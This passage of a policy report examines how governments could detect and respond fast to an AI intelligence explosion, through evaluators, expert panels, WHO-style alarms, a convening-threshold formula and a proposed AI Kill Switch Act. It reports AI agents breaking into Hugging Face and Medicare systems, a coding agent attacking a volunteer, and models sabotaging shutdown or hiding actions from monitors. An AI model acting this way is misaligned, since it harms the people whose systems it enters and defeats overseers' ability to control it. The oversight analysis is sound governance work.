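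The highest American security clearances often take many months to get, and foreigners generally can't get them, which excludes many AI researchers. Most testing doesn't need secret information, so a government can let people start on it while they wait for clearance. Clearances matter more for work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence on foreign developers. For those subjects, officials could clear a reserve of outside experts in advance, as long as someone keeps the list current.

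**Capture by industry.** Evaluators may go easy on a company that could hire them next year or that controls how much they see. It would help to limit how long an evaluator works with one company, as nuclear regulators limit inspectors' time at one site. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have inspected would also help, though it could make recruiting even harder. Using several evaluators gives each less reason to soften a finding that another might publish. CAISI's situation shows that political pressure can threaten independence just as much, and regular publication protects against both.

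CNAS points out that companies have more to lose from sharing information over time, so voluntary arrangements with government will probably become less adequate. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, since the details of an automated research system could be a company's most valuable secret. The case for staying voluntary is that developers cooperate more openly with testers than they would with a regulator, and that a badly designed law could overwhelm a small agency with paperwork. CNAS wants a compulsory scheme in reserve, but it would help only if Congress passed the legal powers beforehand, because a company may stop cooperating just as progress accelerates. CNAS also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information if a company hides something from its evaluators.

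### Governments' own use of AI

A few dozen officials can't read the records of thousands of AI agents. They would need AI systems to sort the records and find what deserves a person's attention. Many governments adopt such tools slowly because of old computer systems, purchasing rules and limits on where officials can put confidential data. Once officials have the tools, their benefits are also hard to measure. When 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that the assistant had made staff more productive.

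Caution about using AI is reasonable in an office that handles benefit claims, where a mistake can leave a family without money. It is harder to justify in a team that monitors AI, because people who use the latest models every day are more likely to notice improvements. The team could start by using AI to analyze old incident reports, since officials already know the right answers and can check what it missed.

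The best AI tools come from the companies that governments need to watch. A model might overlook evidence against its own developer, and its supplier could withdraw it or lose the right to provide it, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An agency that uses Claude to examine Anthropic's records should therefore repeat part of the work with another developer's model and keep an open model running on its own computers as a backup.

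## Can standing expert bodies advise fast enough?

Government evaluators can measure what an AI model does, but ministers also need to know what the results mean and how confident to be in them. They usually ask outside experts for this advice. During an intelligence explosion, the advice could be out of date before the experts agree on it.

### Three kinds of expert body

Proposals for an expert body on AI often start from the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for the world's governments. Two British bodies can work much faster. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets only in a crisis, and the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) is a permanent committee with one subject.

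| | IPCC | SAGE | JCVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A board that governments elect, mostly from governments' own nominees | The government's chief scientific adviser | The health department, after an open competition |
| How they reach a view | Authors assess the research, then governments approve the summary line by line | The chair sums up what the meeting agreed | Members weigh the evidence, including cost-effectiveness, and aim for consensus |
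| How long it takes | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Hours or days | Months or years for routine questions, days in an emergency |

The IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review of its drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Government approval also makes it hard for a country to disown the result later, though politics has made approval harder to get. Even the last stage is slow. The IPCC stopped considering new papers for its 2021 report on climate science at the end of January and published the report in August, a six-month delay that matters little for the climate but would matter a great deal for AI.

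The JCVI can be slow too. Regulators licensed a vaccine against meningitis B in January 2013, the committee recommended it in March 2014, and babies began to receive it in September 2015. The committee was faster on COVID-19 because it started work before there was a vaccine. It published provisional advice on who should be vaccinated first in June 2020 and final advice on December 2, the day regulators authorised the first vaccine. Vaccinations began six days later.

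In England, the health secretary is also legally required to carry out some of the JCVI's recommendations, as far as is practicable, if he asked for them and the vaccine is cost-effective. A permanent committee's independence still depends on how its members are appointed. In June 2025, the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the JCVI's American equivalent.

### SAGE in early 2020

SAGE first met about the new virus on January 22, 2020, nine days before Britain confirmed its first cases. Sir Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, chaired it. Most other members were epidemiologists, virologists, behavioural scientists and public health officials, and specialist groups supplied modelling. SAGE did not advise on the economy.

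Officials first asked how easily the virus spread, how deadly it was and whether travel restrictions would help. In early February, SAGE estimated that halving the number of infected arrivals might delay an epidemic by about five days. According to its minutes, the advice then changed quickly in March:

- On March 5, SAGE said the evidence supported asking people with symptoms, and their households, to isolate within the next week or two.
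- On March 13, it reported that its data were five to seven days old and that the country had more cases than it had thought.
- On March 16, it advised further social distancing as soon as possible. Modellers at Imperial College London had projected about 250,000 deaths under the existing approach.
- On March 18, it supported closing schools.
- On March 23, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. A week earlier it had thought cases were doubling every five or six. The prime minister announced a lockdown that evening.

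This was SAGE's 18th meeting in two months. The problem was poor data, and a group that met daily would have made the same mistake with the same figures. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every five and a half days, but sixteenfold if they double every three and a half.

Hallett found that SAGE gave good advice very quickly, but that ministers limited its usefulness by not setting clear objectives. Scientists can estimate how many people will die under each policy, but ministers have to decide how much economic damage is acceptable to prevent those deaths. Until they do, the experts have to guess which policies are worth modelling. Ministers often said they were following the science, which made it sound as if the scientists were making the decisions.

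### What a week's delay cost

The Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. It called February 2020 "a lost month", in which Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings. Ministers might have avoided a lockdown if they had introduced voluntary measures before March 16, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. In the Inquiry's view, they had no choice but to impose one by March 23, but only because of their own earlier failures.

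The best-known finding of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* is its estimate that England would have had 48% fewer deaths up to July 1, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. The figure matches a 2021 study by Knock, Whittles and colleagues. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

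Critics object that the calculation overstates the lockdown's effect. Simon Wood, a statistician, used death records to estimate when people were infected, and concluded that infections had probably started to fall before March 23, as people responded to earlier advice. The model also came from a group that included members of SAGE, and it covers only the first wave. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have protected might have caught the virus later, although by then doctors had better treatments and vaccines were on the way.

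These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the case for speed. If voluntary changes accounted for much of the effect, making them a week earlier would also have saved many lives.

### What the government changed

The UK Government (2026) responded in March 2026 and broadly agreed with the Inquiry. It had already changed SAGE's guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland can observe from the start of an emergency. It also promised to improve its register of experts during 2026. The Inquiry wanted regular open calls for applicants, but the government would only explore these in the longer term because of the work involved. It pointed out that no register can cover every emergency, so officials also need quick ways to find experts who aren't on it.

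The government was more cautious about publishing advice. The Inquiry wanted expert groups' minutes and technical advice released at the earliest opportunity, with limited exceptions. In its response, the government promises to publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate", but says that ministers may hold some back if sharing them could cause harm in a new kind of emergency. An AI emergency could easily qualify, for example if the advice explained how a model had escaped. The exception is reasonable, but it would be safer if someone other than the minister receiving the advice decided when to use it.

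By 2027, the government will also review the terms on which experts serve. It plans guidance on when to compensate universities and private companies whose staff spend a long time on SAGE. This matters for AI because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that built them. SAGE might not understand the problem without these people, but it might be reluctant to recommend shutting anything down if it included too many of them.

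### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), was published on February 3, 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it and, according to the report, had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback on the report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

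This arrangement connects governments to the report without giving them a veto, which is a large part of why it can appear every year. The drawback is that no government has to accept its conclusions. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

A year between editions proved too long. The first edition covered evidence only up to December 5, 2024, eight weeks before publication. In those weeks OpenAI announced results from o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. The team then published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, before the second edition.

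These updates help, but the field still moves faster than they do. A minister who relied on the second edition in August 2026 would have missed the steep rise since February in Anthropic's index of research led by Claude. That rise was one of the clearest signs so far that AI research was becoming automated.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American objections. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, and it can issue shorter briefs when it sees a need. It can't cover military uses of AI, which would be a large part of any race between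 the United States and China.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. The panel also reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A shared source of evidence is most useful to those countries because they have nothing like Britain's AI Security Institute.

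The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on September 21. It examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems and concluded that stopping them did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control, and it describes approaches used in aviation, nuclear power and computer security as options rather than recommendations.

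The panel presents its annual reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum with no power to regulate. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, and the panel will present its first comprehensive report at the next session, in New York in May 2027. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a Chatham House commentary, called the two bodies "mostly powerless" but argued that they could set important agendas. The brief supports this view, since it reached world leaders in the week they gathered in New York, but they were free to ignore it.

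### How old was the panel's evidence?

The newest sources in the July report are from about a month before publication, which is very fast for an international body. The report gives a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the report's figure was out of date within five months.

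The more serious gap was what the companies had not disclosed. The panel has no right to inspect a company's internal records. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, one of the year's most important incidents, took place between May and July, at about the time the panel was finishing its report on AI risks. The panel published its brief about two months after the break-in, but even that could be too slow in an intelligence explosion.

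Nearly six months passed between the resolution and the appointment of the panel's members, who then produced their first report within four months of their first meeting. A government or international body that waited for an intelligence explosion before choosing its experts could spend longer appointing them than waiting for their advice.

### Speed, access and authority

The panel gained speed partly by giving up formal agreement. Its July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel released the September brief unedited, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. This trade-off seems sensible as long as readers know which kind of document they are reading and the panel corrects its mistakes publicly. It has promised to post updated versions of the brief and keep the earlier ones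 available.

A quick report can still mislead through its choice of subject. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated poor security at OpenAI as a mysterious failure of the model, and that companies' legal liability deserved more attention than technical fixes. The panel did say in its press release that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. But the criticism shows that a body isn't neutral just because it makes no recommendations. A minister may fund alignment research if the report is about misaligned agents, or change the law on damages if it is about careless companies.

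It is hard for an expert body to be independent of AI companies and also know what they are doing. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These members may understand frontier models better than their colleagues do, but they can't freely share their employers' secrets and have a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. Experts from outside the industry are free to criticise it but depend on what it publishes. The panel warns that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

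The panel's funding raises a similar problem. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support its secretariat. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the July report for not explaining how the panel manages its donors' influence, its members' interests or disagreements over the text. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Without published rules, outsiders can't rule out that such links changed a finding, though the links don't prove that they did.

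The bodies are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. If all three reach the same conclusion, a government should not count them as three separate opinions.

Finally, experts who are supposed only to advise can find it hard not to campaign for policies. Two days after the panel published a brief with no recommendations, Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is entitled to give his opinion, and ministers may want to hear it, but governments that oppose licensing could now treat the panel's evidence as part of a campaign. SAGE had the opposite problem when ministers presented their own decisions as the scientists'. Publishing the evidence, the experts'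 personal recommendations and the government's reasons separately would help in both cases.

### Which remedies would help?

**Rolling updates.** Expert bodies can keep their evidence more current by reporting more often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed reports every six months, plus special ones on urgent topics. Small working groups would release both as drafts, without waiting for a larger committee. This would remove one cause of delay, but officials have little time to read frequent, long documents. An update would be more useful if it covered only what had changed since the last one and whether any advice should change as a result.

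The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) was ready in December 2020 because it had spent at least six months on one question, who should be vaccinated first. An AI panel could answer the same few questions every month, such as how much of its research each frontier developer has automated, whether people can still check that work, and what evidence would justify slowing the research down. Ministers would have to agree on the questions beforehand, which would make them think about their objectives. Fixed questions can also lock in wrong assumptions, as Britain's influenza plan did, so panel members should be able to add questions of their own.

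A register like SAGE's saves time, but an AI panel would also need some members who already have security clearance and confidentiality agreements with the developers. These members could examine secret evidence and tell the rest of the panel their conclusions. The others would have to take much of this on trust, so the cleared members should include people known to disagree with each other. A developer could still refuse to show them anything unless a law required it to.

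SAGE's minutes usually gave an agreed view without naming anyone who disagreed. On March 13, 2020, they recorded unanimous agreement that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. That was a fair warning about what would happen when restrictions ended, but it didn't settle whether suppression was worthwhile, and SAGE called for much stronger measures three days later. A minister would have benefited from a record of how members differed on whether to suppress the virus.

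The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee shows that a group can publish its disagreements and still act quickly. Its nine members set interest rates by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted along with the decision. In March 2020 the committee held two unscheduled votes nine days apart. On a panel advising on AI, public votes might tempt scientists to please an employer or an audience, and might make some unwilling to change their minds. The panel could reduce that pressure by asking dissenters to explain their view briefly and say what evidence would change it.

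The UN panel reports that AI may have cut the work of screening scientific papers by about 60% in some settings. If screening takes up 30% of the work on a report, that saves only 18% of the total. Experts still have to judge the evidence and settle their disagreements, and the IPCC's member governments would still have to approve every line. AI would save more time if it kept a draft answer to each standing question up to date, so that members could concentrate on what had changed.

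Using AI models to summarize research would also make the panel dependent on models from the companies it assesses. A model might leave out an inconvenient study or describe a weak result too confidently, and members in a hurry might not notice. They could test for this by adding papers with known flaws to those being summarized and comparing summaries from different developers' models. They would also need to keep reading some of the original research, or they would eventually lose the ability to tell when the summaries were wrong.

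## When should decision-makers be convened, and who decides?

Expert advice is useful only if people with the power to act meet in time to hear it. Before that can happen, someone has to detect the problem, report it to an authority, judge how serious it is, and convene the people who can order a response. Any of these stages can cause delay, and speeding up one does little to speed up the others. For example, a government that can assemble its ministers within an hour will still respond late if the company that noticed the problem takes three months to report it.

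The World Health Organization (WHO) has one of the best-documented records of such decisions. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern, usually on the advice of a committee of outside experts.

### How long WHO takes to raise the alarm

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | Committee first met | WHO declared an emergency | Days from learning to declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
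| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 6, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, Congo | August 1, 2018 | October 17, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 22, 2020 | January 30, 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 5, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 12 |

Arranging the meeting takes little of this time. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first committee, on influenza in 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of WHO's decision to call it. The long delays came from making judgments, including whether to call a committee at all.

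In 2014, WHO staff raised the possibility of declaring Ebola an emergency two months before the WHO did so, according to Associated Press' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. Officials worried about angering the affected countries, hurting their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. A June 10 memo quoted by CTV News warned the director-general that even convening a committee could look like a "hostile act". A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics played any role, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

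In the Congo outbreak that began in 2018, the committee advised against a declaration at its first three meetings. By the third, in June 2019, the virus had crossed into Uganda, but the acting chair said there was little to gain and a lot to lose from a declaration. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. Its caution was more defensible than in 2014, because health workers were already vaccinating people on a large scale and a declaration might not have added much.

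The WHO's COVID-19 emergency committee split over whether to advise declaring an emergency at its first meeting, on January 22 and 23, 2020. It advised a declaration on January 30, as one of its members, Jee (2020), recounts in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. Between the meetings, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because testing was catching up. Many governments then did little until March, since a declaration doesn't oblige anyone to act.

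### Why the committees hesitated

A declaration can do serious economic harm to the country that reports the disease, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. During the West African Ebola outbreak, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. Occupational Health & Safety's *Absorbing the Lessons of WHO's Ebola Response* (2015) reports that an independent panel concluded these measures helped delay the declaration. Barbara Stocking, who chaired the panel, said that such bans "not only frighten people out of declaring" but also keep out supplies and medical staff, according to *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015).

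WHO also had only two options, to declare an emergency or not. The panel called this a "binary decision" and wanted an intermediate level so that a committee could meet earlier in a crisis. WHO officials are reluctant to declare an emergency against a government's wishes, because they need its cooperation to work in its territory. The panel suggested penalties for countries that impose unjustified bans, but Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued that governments were unlikely to agree to such penalties.

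Member states amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these emergency declarations, with effect from September 2025. The amendments added a level above the existing alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that threaten to spread widely and overwhelm health systems. WHO can now declare an emergency while making clear that it isn't a pandemic. But the amendments did not add the lower level the panel had asked for, so WHO still has no formal way to signal that something might become an emergency.

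### The fast declaration of 2026

On May 17, 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola, in Congo and Uganda. He was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). He had consulted the two countries' health ministers, and the committee endorsed his decision two days later.

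The earlier stages had gone badly. Reuters (2026) reported that the outbreak had probably started about two months before. According to WHO (2026), the first known patient fell ill on April 24, and WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on May 5, after four health workers had died within four days. Investigators reached the area on May 13, and a laboratory confirmed the virus on May 15. The first tests were negative because they could not detect this type of Ebola, and medical staff initially failed to send the samples for further testing.

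WHO declared an emergency two days after the outbreak was confirmed, but the virus had already been spreading for roughly two months. The quick decision could not make up for the late detection. By November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is more than twice as many deaths as in the outbreak of 2018–2020. Fighting in the area and the lack of an approved vaccine also made the virus hard to contain, so nobody can tell how much worse the outbreak would have been if WHO had declared the emergency later.

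Helen Clark, who co-chairs the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, says that by the time an emergency is declared, it is already too late for many people (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). WHO declared emergencies over mpox in 2022 and again in 2024, although the virus had circulated in Africa for more than 50 years. In 2023, cases were rising in Congo and a new variant was spreading, but the country had no vaccines.

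### A rule for when to convene

Officials have to weigh the risk of meeting when there is no emergency against the risk of waiting when there is one. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the harm from a false alarm, and L the avoidable loss, which is the extra harm that waiting would cause in a real emergency.

If officials meet, they make a mistake only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If they wait, the expected cost is p × L. Meeting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

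p > C / (C + L)

If a false alarm costs $1 million and waiting would cost $99 million, officials should meet whenever the probability is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 meetings could prove unnecessary and the policy would still be right. L, the loss from waiting, includes only harm that a meeting could prevent. If nobody at the meeting has the power or means to act, L is zero and the threshold is 100%, so there is no point in meeting.

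When a threat grows exponentially, L depends heavily on how long officials would have to wait for another chance to decide. Suppose a problem will do $10 million of damage if officials act today, and this figure doubles every three days. After t days, the avoidable loss is $10 million × (2^(t/3) − 1). With a false alarm costing $5 million, the thresholds are:

| Wait until the next chance to decide | Avoidable loss | Threshold for meeting now |
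|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $10 million | 33% |
| 6 days | $30 million | 14% |
| 12 days | $150 million | 3% |
| 24 days | $2.55 billion | 0.2% |

If the damage doubled every 30 days instead, a six-day wait would cost only about $1.5 million, and the threshold would be 77%. Waiting can then make sense because officials will know more next week. A group that meets monthly should act on much weaker signs than one that can reconvene at any time and wait for better evidence.

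Early growth rates are a poor guide to the longer term. Between WHO's reports of May 18 and May 24, 2026, Congo's confirmed Ebola cases rose from 33 to 105, doubling about every 3.6 days. WHO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026) urged caution about the figures because of delays in the data. Projecting that rate forward to August 26 would have given nearly eight billion cases, but WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 5,794. The formula is therefore most useful for deciding whether to wait a few more days.

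### Cheap steps and drastic ones

Evidence can be strong enough to justify a meeting but too weak to justify a shutdown. The invented figures below illustrate how the threshold of evidence rises with the harm a mistake would do.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Avoidable loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officers hold a call | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Ministers meet the developer | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
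| The developer restricts its model | $100 million | $1 billion | 9% |
| The developer shuts the model down worldwide | $3 billion | $5 billion | 38% |

Steps that take little time or effort also produce information. If a call between duty officers leads them to raise their estimate of the probability from 0.5% to 15%, they have grounds for restricting the model but not yet for shutting it down. If a faulty sensor turns out to have caused the alarm, they have lost an hour. This is the main argument for graded alerts, and it is why it matters that the health regulations lack a lower alert level.

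In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, convened the heads of large banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The meeting took little effort and did not have to wait for an attack on a bank, and those attending could order their own staff to fix weaknesses. News of such a meeting might frighten customers or investors, but a successful attack could do far more harm.

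However, the officials called the meeting because they happened to be worried enough, not because an agreed trigger had been met. In June, the same administration went straight to the export controls on Anthropic's models, partly because it had no milder legal tool ready.

### Which AI incidents should raise an alarm?

Officials can seldom put a number on p, so they need criteria they can check. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors work through them in order and either escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or discard it:

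1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall within the scheme's scope?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors treat them as one.
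5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion copies a feature of the health regulations. Governments normally have to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that meets two of four conditions, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad. But *Global Public Health Security* explains that they have to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, whatever the circumstances. This skips the assessment for the diseases where delay would be most dangerous.

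Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for espionage. Two led to alerts, one of them after a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. The assessors discarded three, including an alleged ricin poisoning plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

The test exposed weaknesses in existing rules. Many require proof of harm, but a developer that detects a theft of its model usually can't see what the thief does with it. Most rules also treat each incident separately, so they miss damage that builds up from thousands of small ones. AI developers are usually the first to see a danger but have the least incentive to report it, just as a country has little incentive to report a danger if it expects trade bans in response. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting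 should be compulsory.

They also point out that some harms have no clear beginning, so a trigger tied to an event will never go off. They propose monitoring a normal level and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This approach suits an intelligence explosion better than a list of incidents would. Governments could agree to meet if, for example, a developer's efficiency gains in one quarter were twice their usual size.

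Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms, and different assessors might have judged them differently. Setting a threshold requires knowing that rate, because the right level depends on the harm from false alarms as well as from missed incidents.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, so for about three months officials could not assess the incident or convene anyone. The prime minister later called the direct effects minor, but damage that doubled every two weeks would have grown about 64-fold in 12 weeks.

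A loss of developer control would have led to immediate escalation under the criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues, but only if somebody had reported it. Requiring the developer to notify any government whose systems its agents enter might have helped Australia, but faster ministerial meetings would not have. The requirement would need to apply from the first credible sign of a breach, because a company that must first establish the damage can spend weeks investigating.

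### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give the US government graded powers over AI systems. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company if:

- it offers an AI system to others, other than for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use;
- the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices;
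- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. An incident qualifies if a system:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
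- conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

If the homeland security secretary finds that such an incident has occurred, the secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. A company would pay up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

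The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but the bill might not have covered either. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. In the Anthropic case, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which doesn't clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

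The exclusion of unreleased models is a bigger problem for an intelligence explosion, which would probably begin inside a company. CISA might be able to close this gap when it makes its yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems. The 15-day deadline is also long, since a threat that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold before the report was due. The secretary could issue an order only after an incident, whereas the threshold rule would sometimes justify acting on a modest probability.

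The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but his chances may then be better because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

### The case against strong triggers

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to identify a covered incident, so Charles (2026) overstates the problem in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by objecting that the act would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". But a coding tool that deletes the wrong database is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, so a hostile administration could find a covered incident at almost any large developer.

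The threshold formula is open to the same abuse. If officials claim that waiting might cost $1 trillion, the threshold for a $3 billion shutdown falls to about 0.3%, and they can justify it on almost any evidence. A very large L can be a good reason to act early when the harm would be irreversible, but officials who cite one should also explain how a shutdown would prevent that harm, because L includes only the harm a shutdown would prevent.

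Frequent alarms also lose their effect. From 2002 the US government rated the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale. The national rating never fell to either of the two lowest levels, so people had little reason to pay attention to it. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date unless officials renew them.

Alarm fatigue adds to C. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to respond to the next real emergency, and their failure to respond would cost $1 billion. Each false alarm then costs an extra $10 million. In the earlier example with a six-day wait, this raises C from $5 million to $15 million and the threshold from 14% to 33%. Keeping the first steps quiet and routine, such as a weekly call between duty officers, would avoid much of this cost.

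People will also argue about whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose governments had agreed to act when a developer's progress reached twice its earlier pace. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to that threshold, with a range that extended well to either side. This uncertainty would matter little if crossing the threshold only started a meeting, where METR could present its evidence. It would matter much more if crossing it stopped a company's research, because the company could contest the measurement for months. The problem is harder still if the law imposes the consequence without a meeting.

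The AI Kill Switch Act includes some safeguards. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. But its request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, the court would have no deadline, and the bill doesn't say when an order ends. Making orders expire after a week or two unless a court or an independent panel renewed them would protect companies much better and still let the government act at once.

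WHO's handling of the 2026 outbreak suggests how to divide the authority. One person acted immediately, and a committee reviewed the decision within two days. For AI, a government could let many people call a meeting, including agency heads, outside evaluators and developers, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. It could let one official order a short restriction, but require agreement from several officials who don't all answer to the same minister before a longer shutdown.

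## Can laws be written to act on their own when a threshold is crossed?

Getting several officials to agree takes time and may fail. A law can avoid this problem with a self-executing trigger, which sets the consequence in advance so that it takes effect without a new decision. Governments already rely on automatic rules in recessions, which provide a long record to learn from.

### How taxes and benefits cushion a recession

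Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that adjust during a recession without a new vote. When a worker's pay falls, her income tax falls too, and if she loses her job she can claim unemployment benefit.

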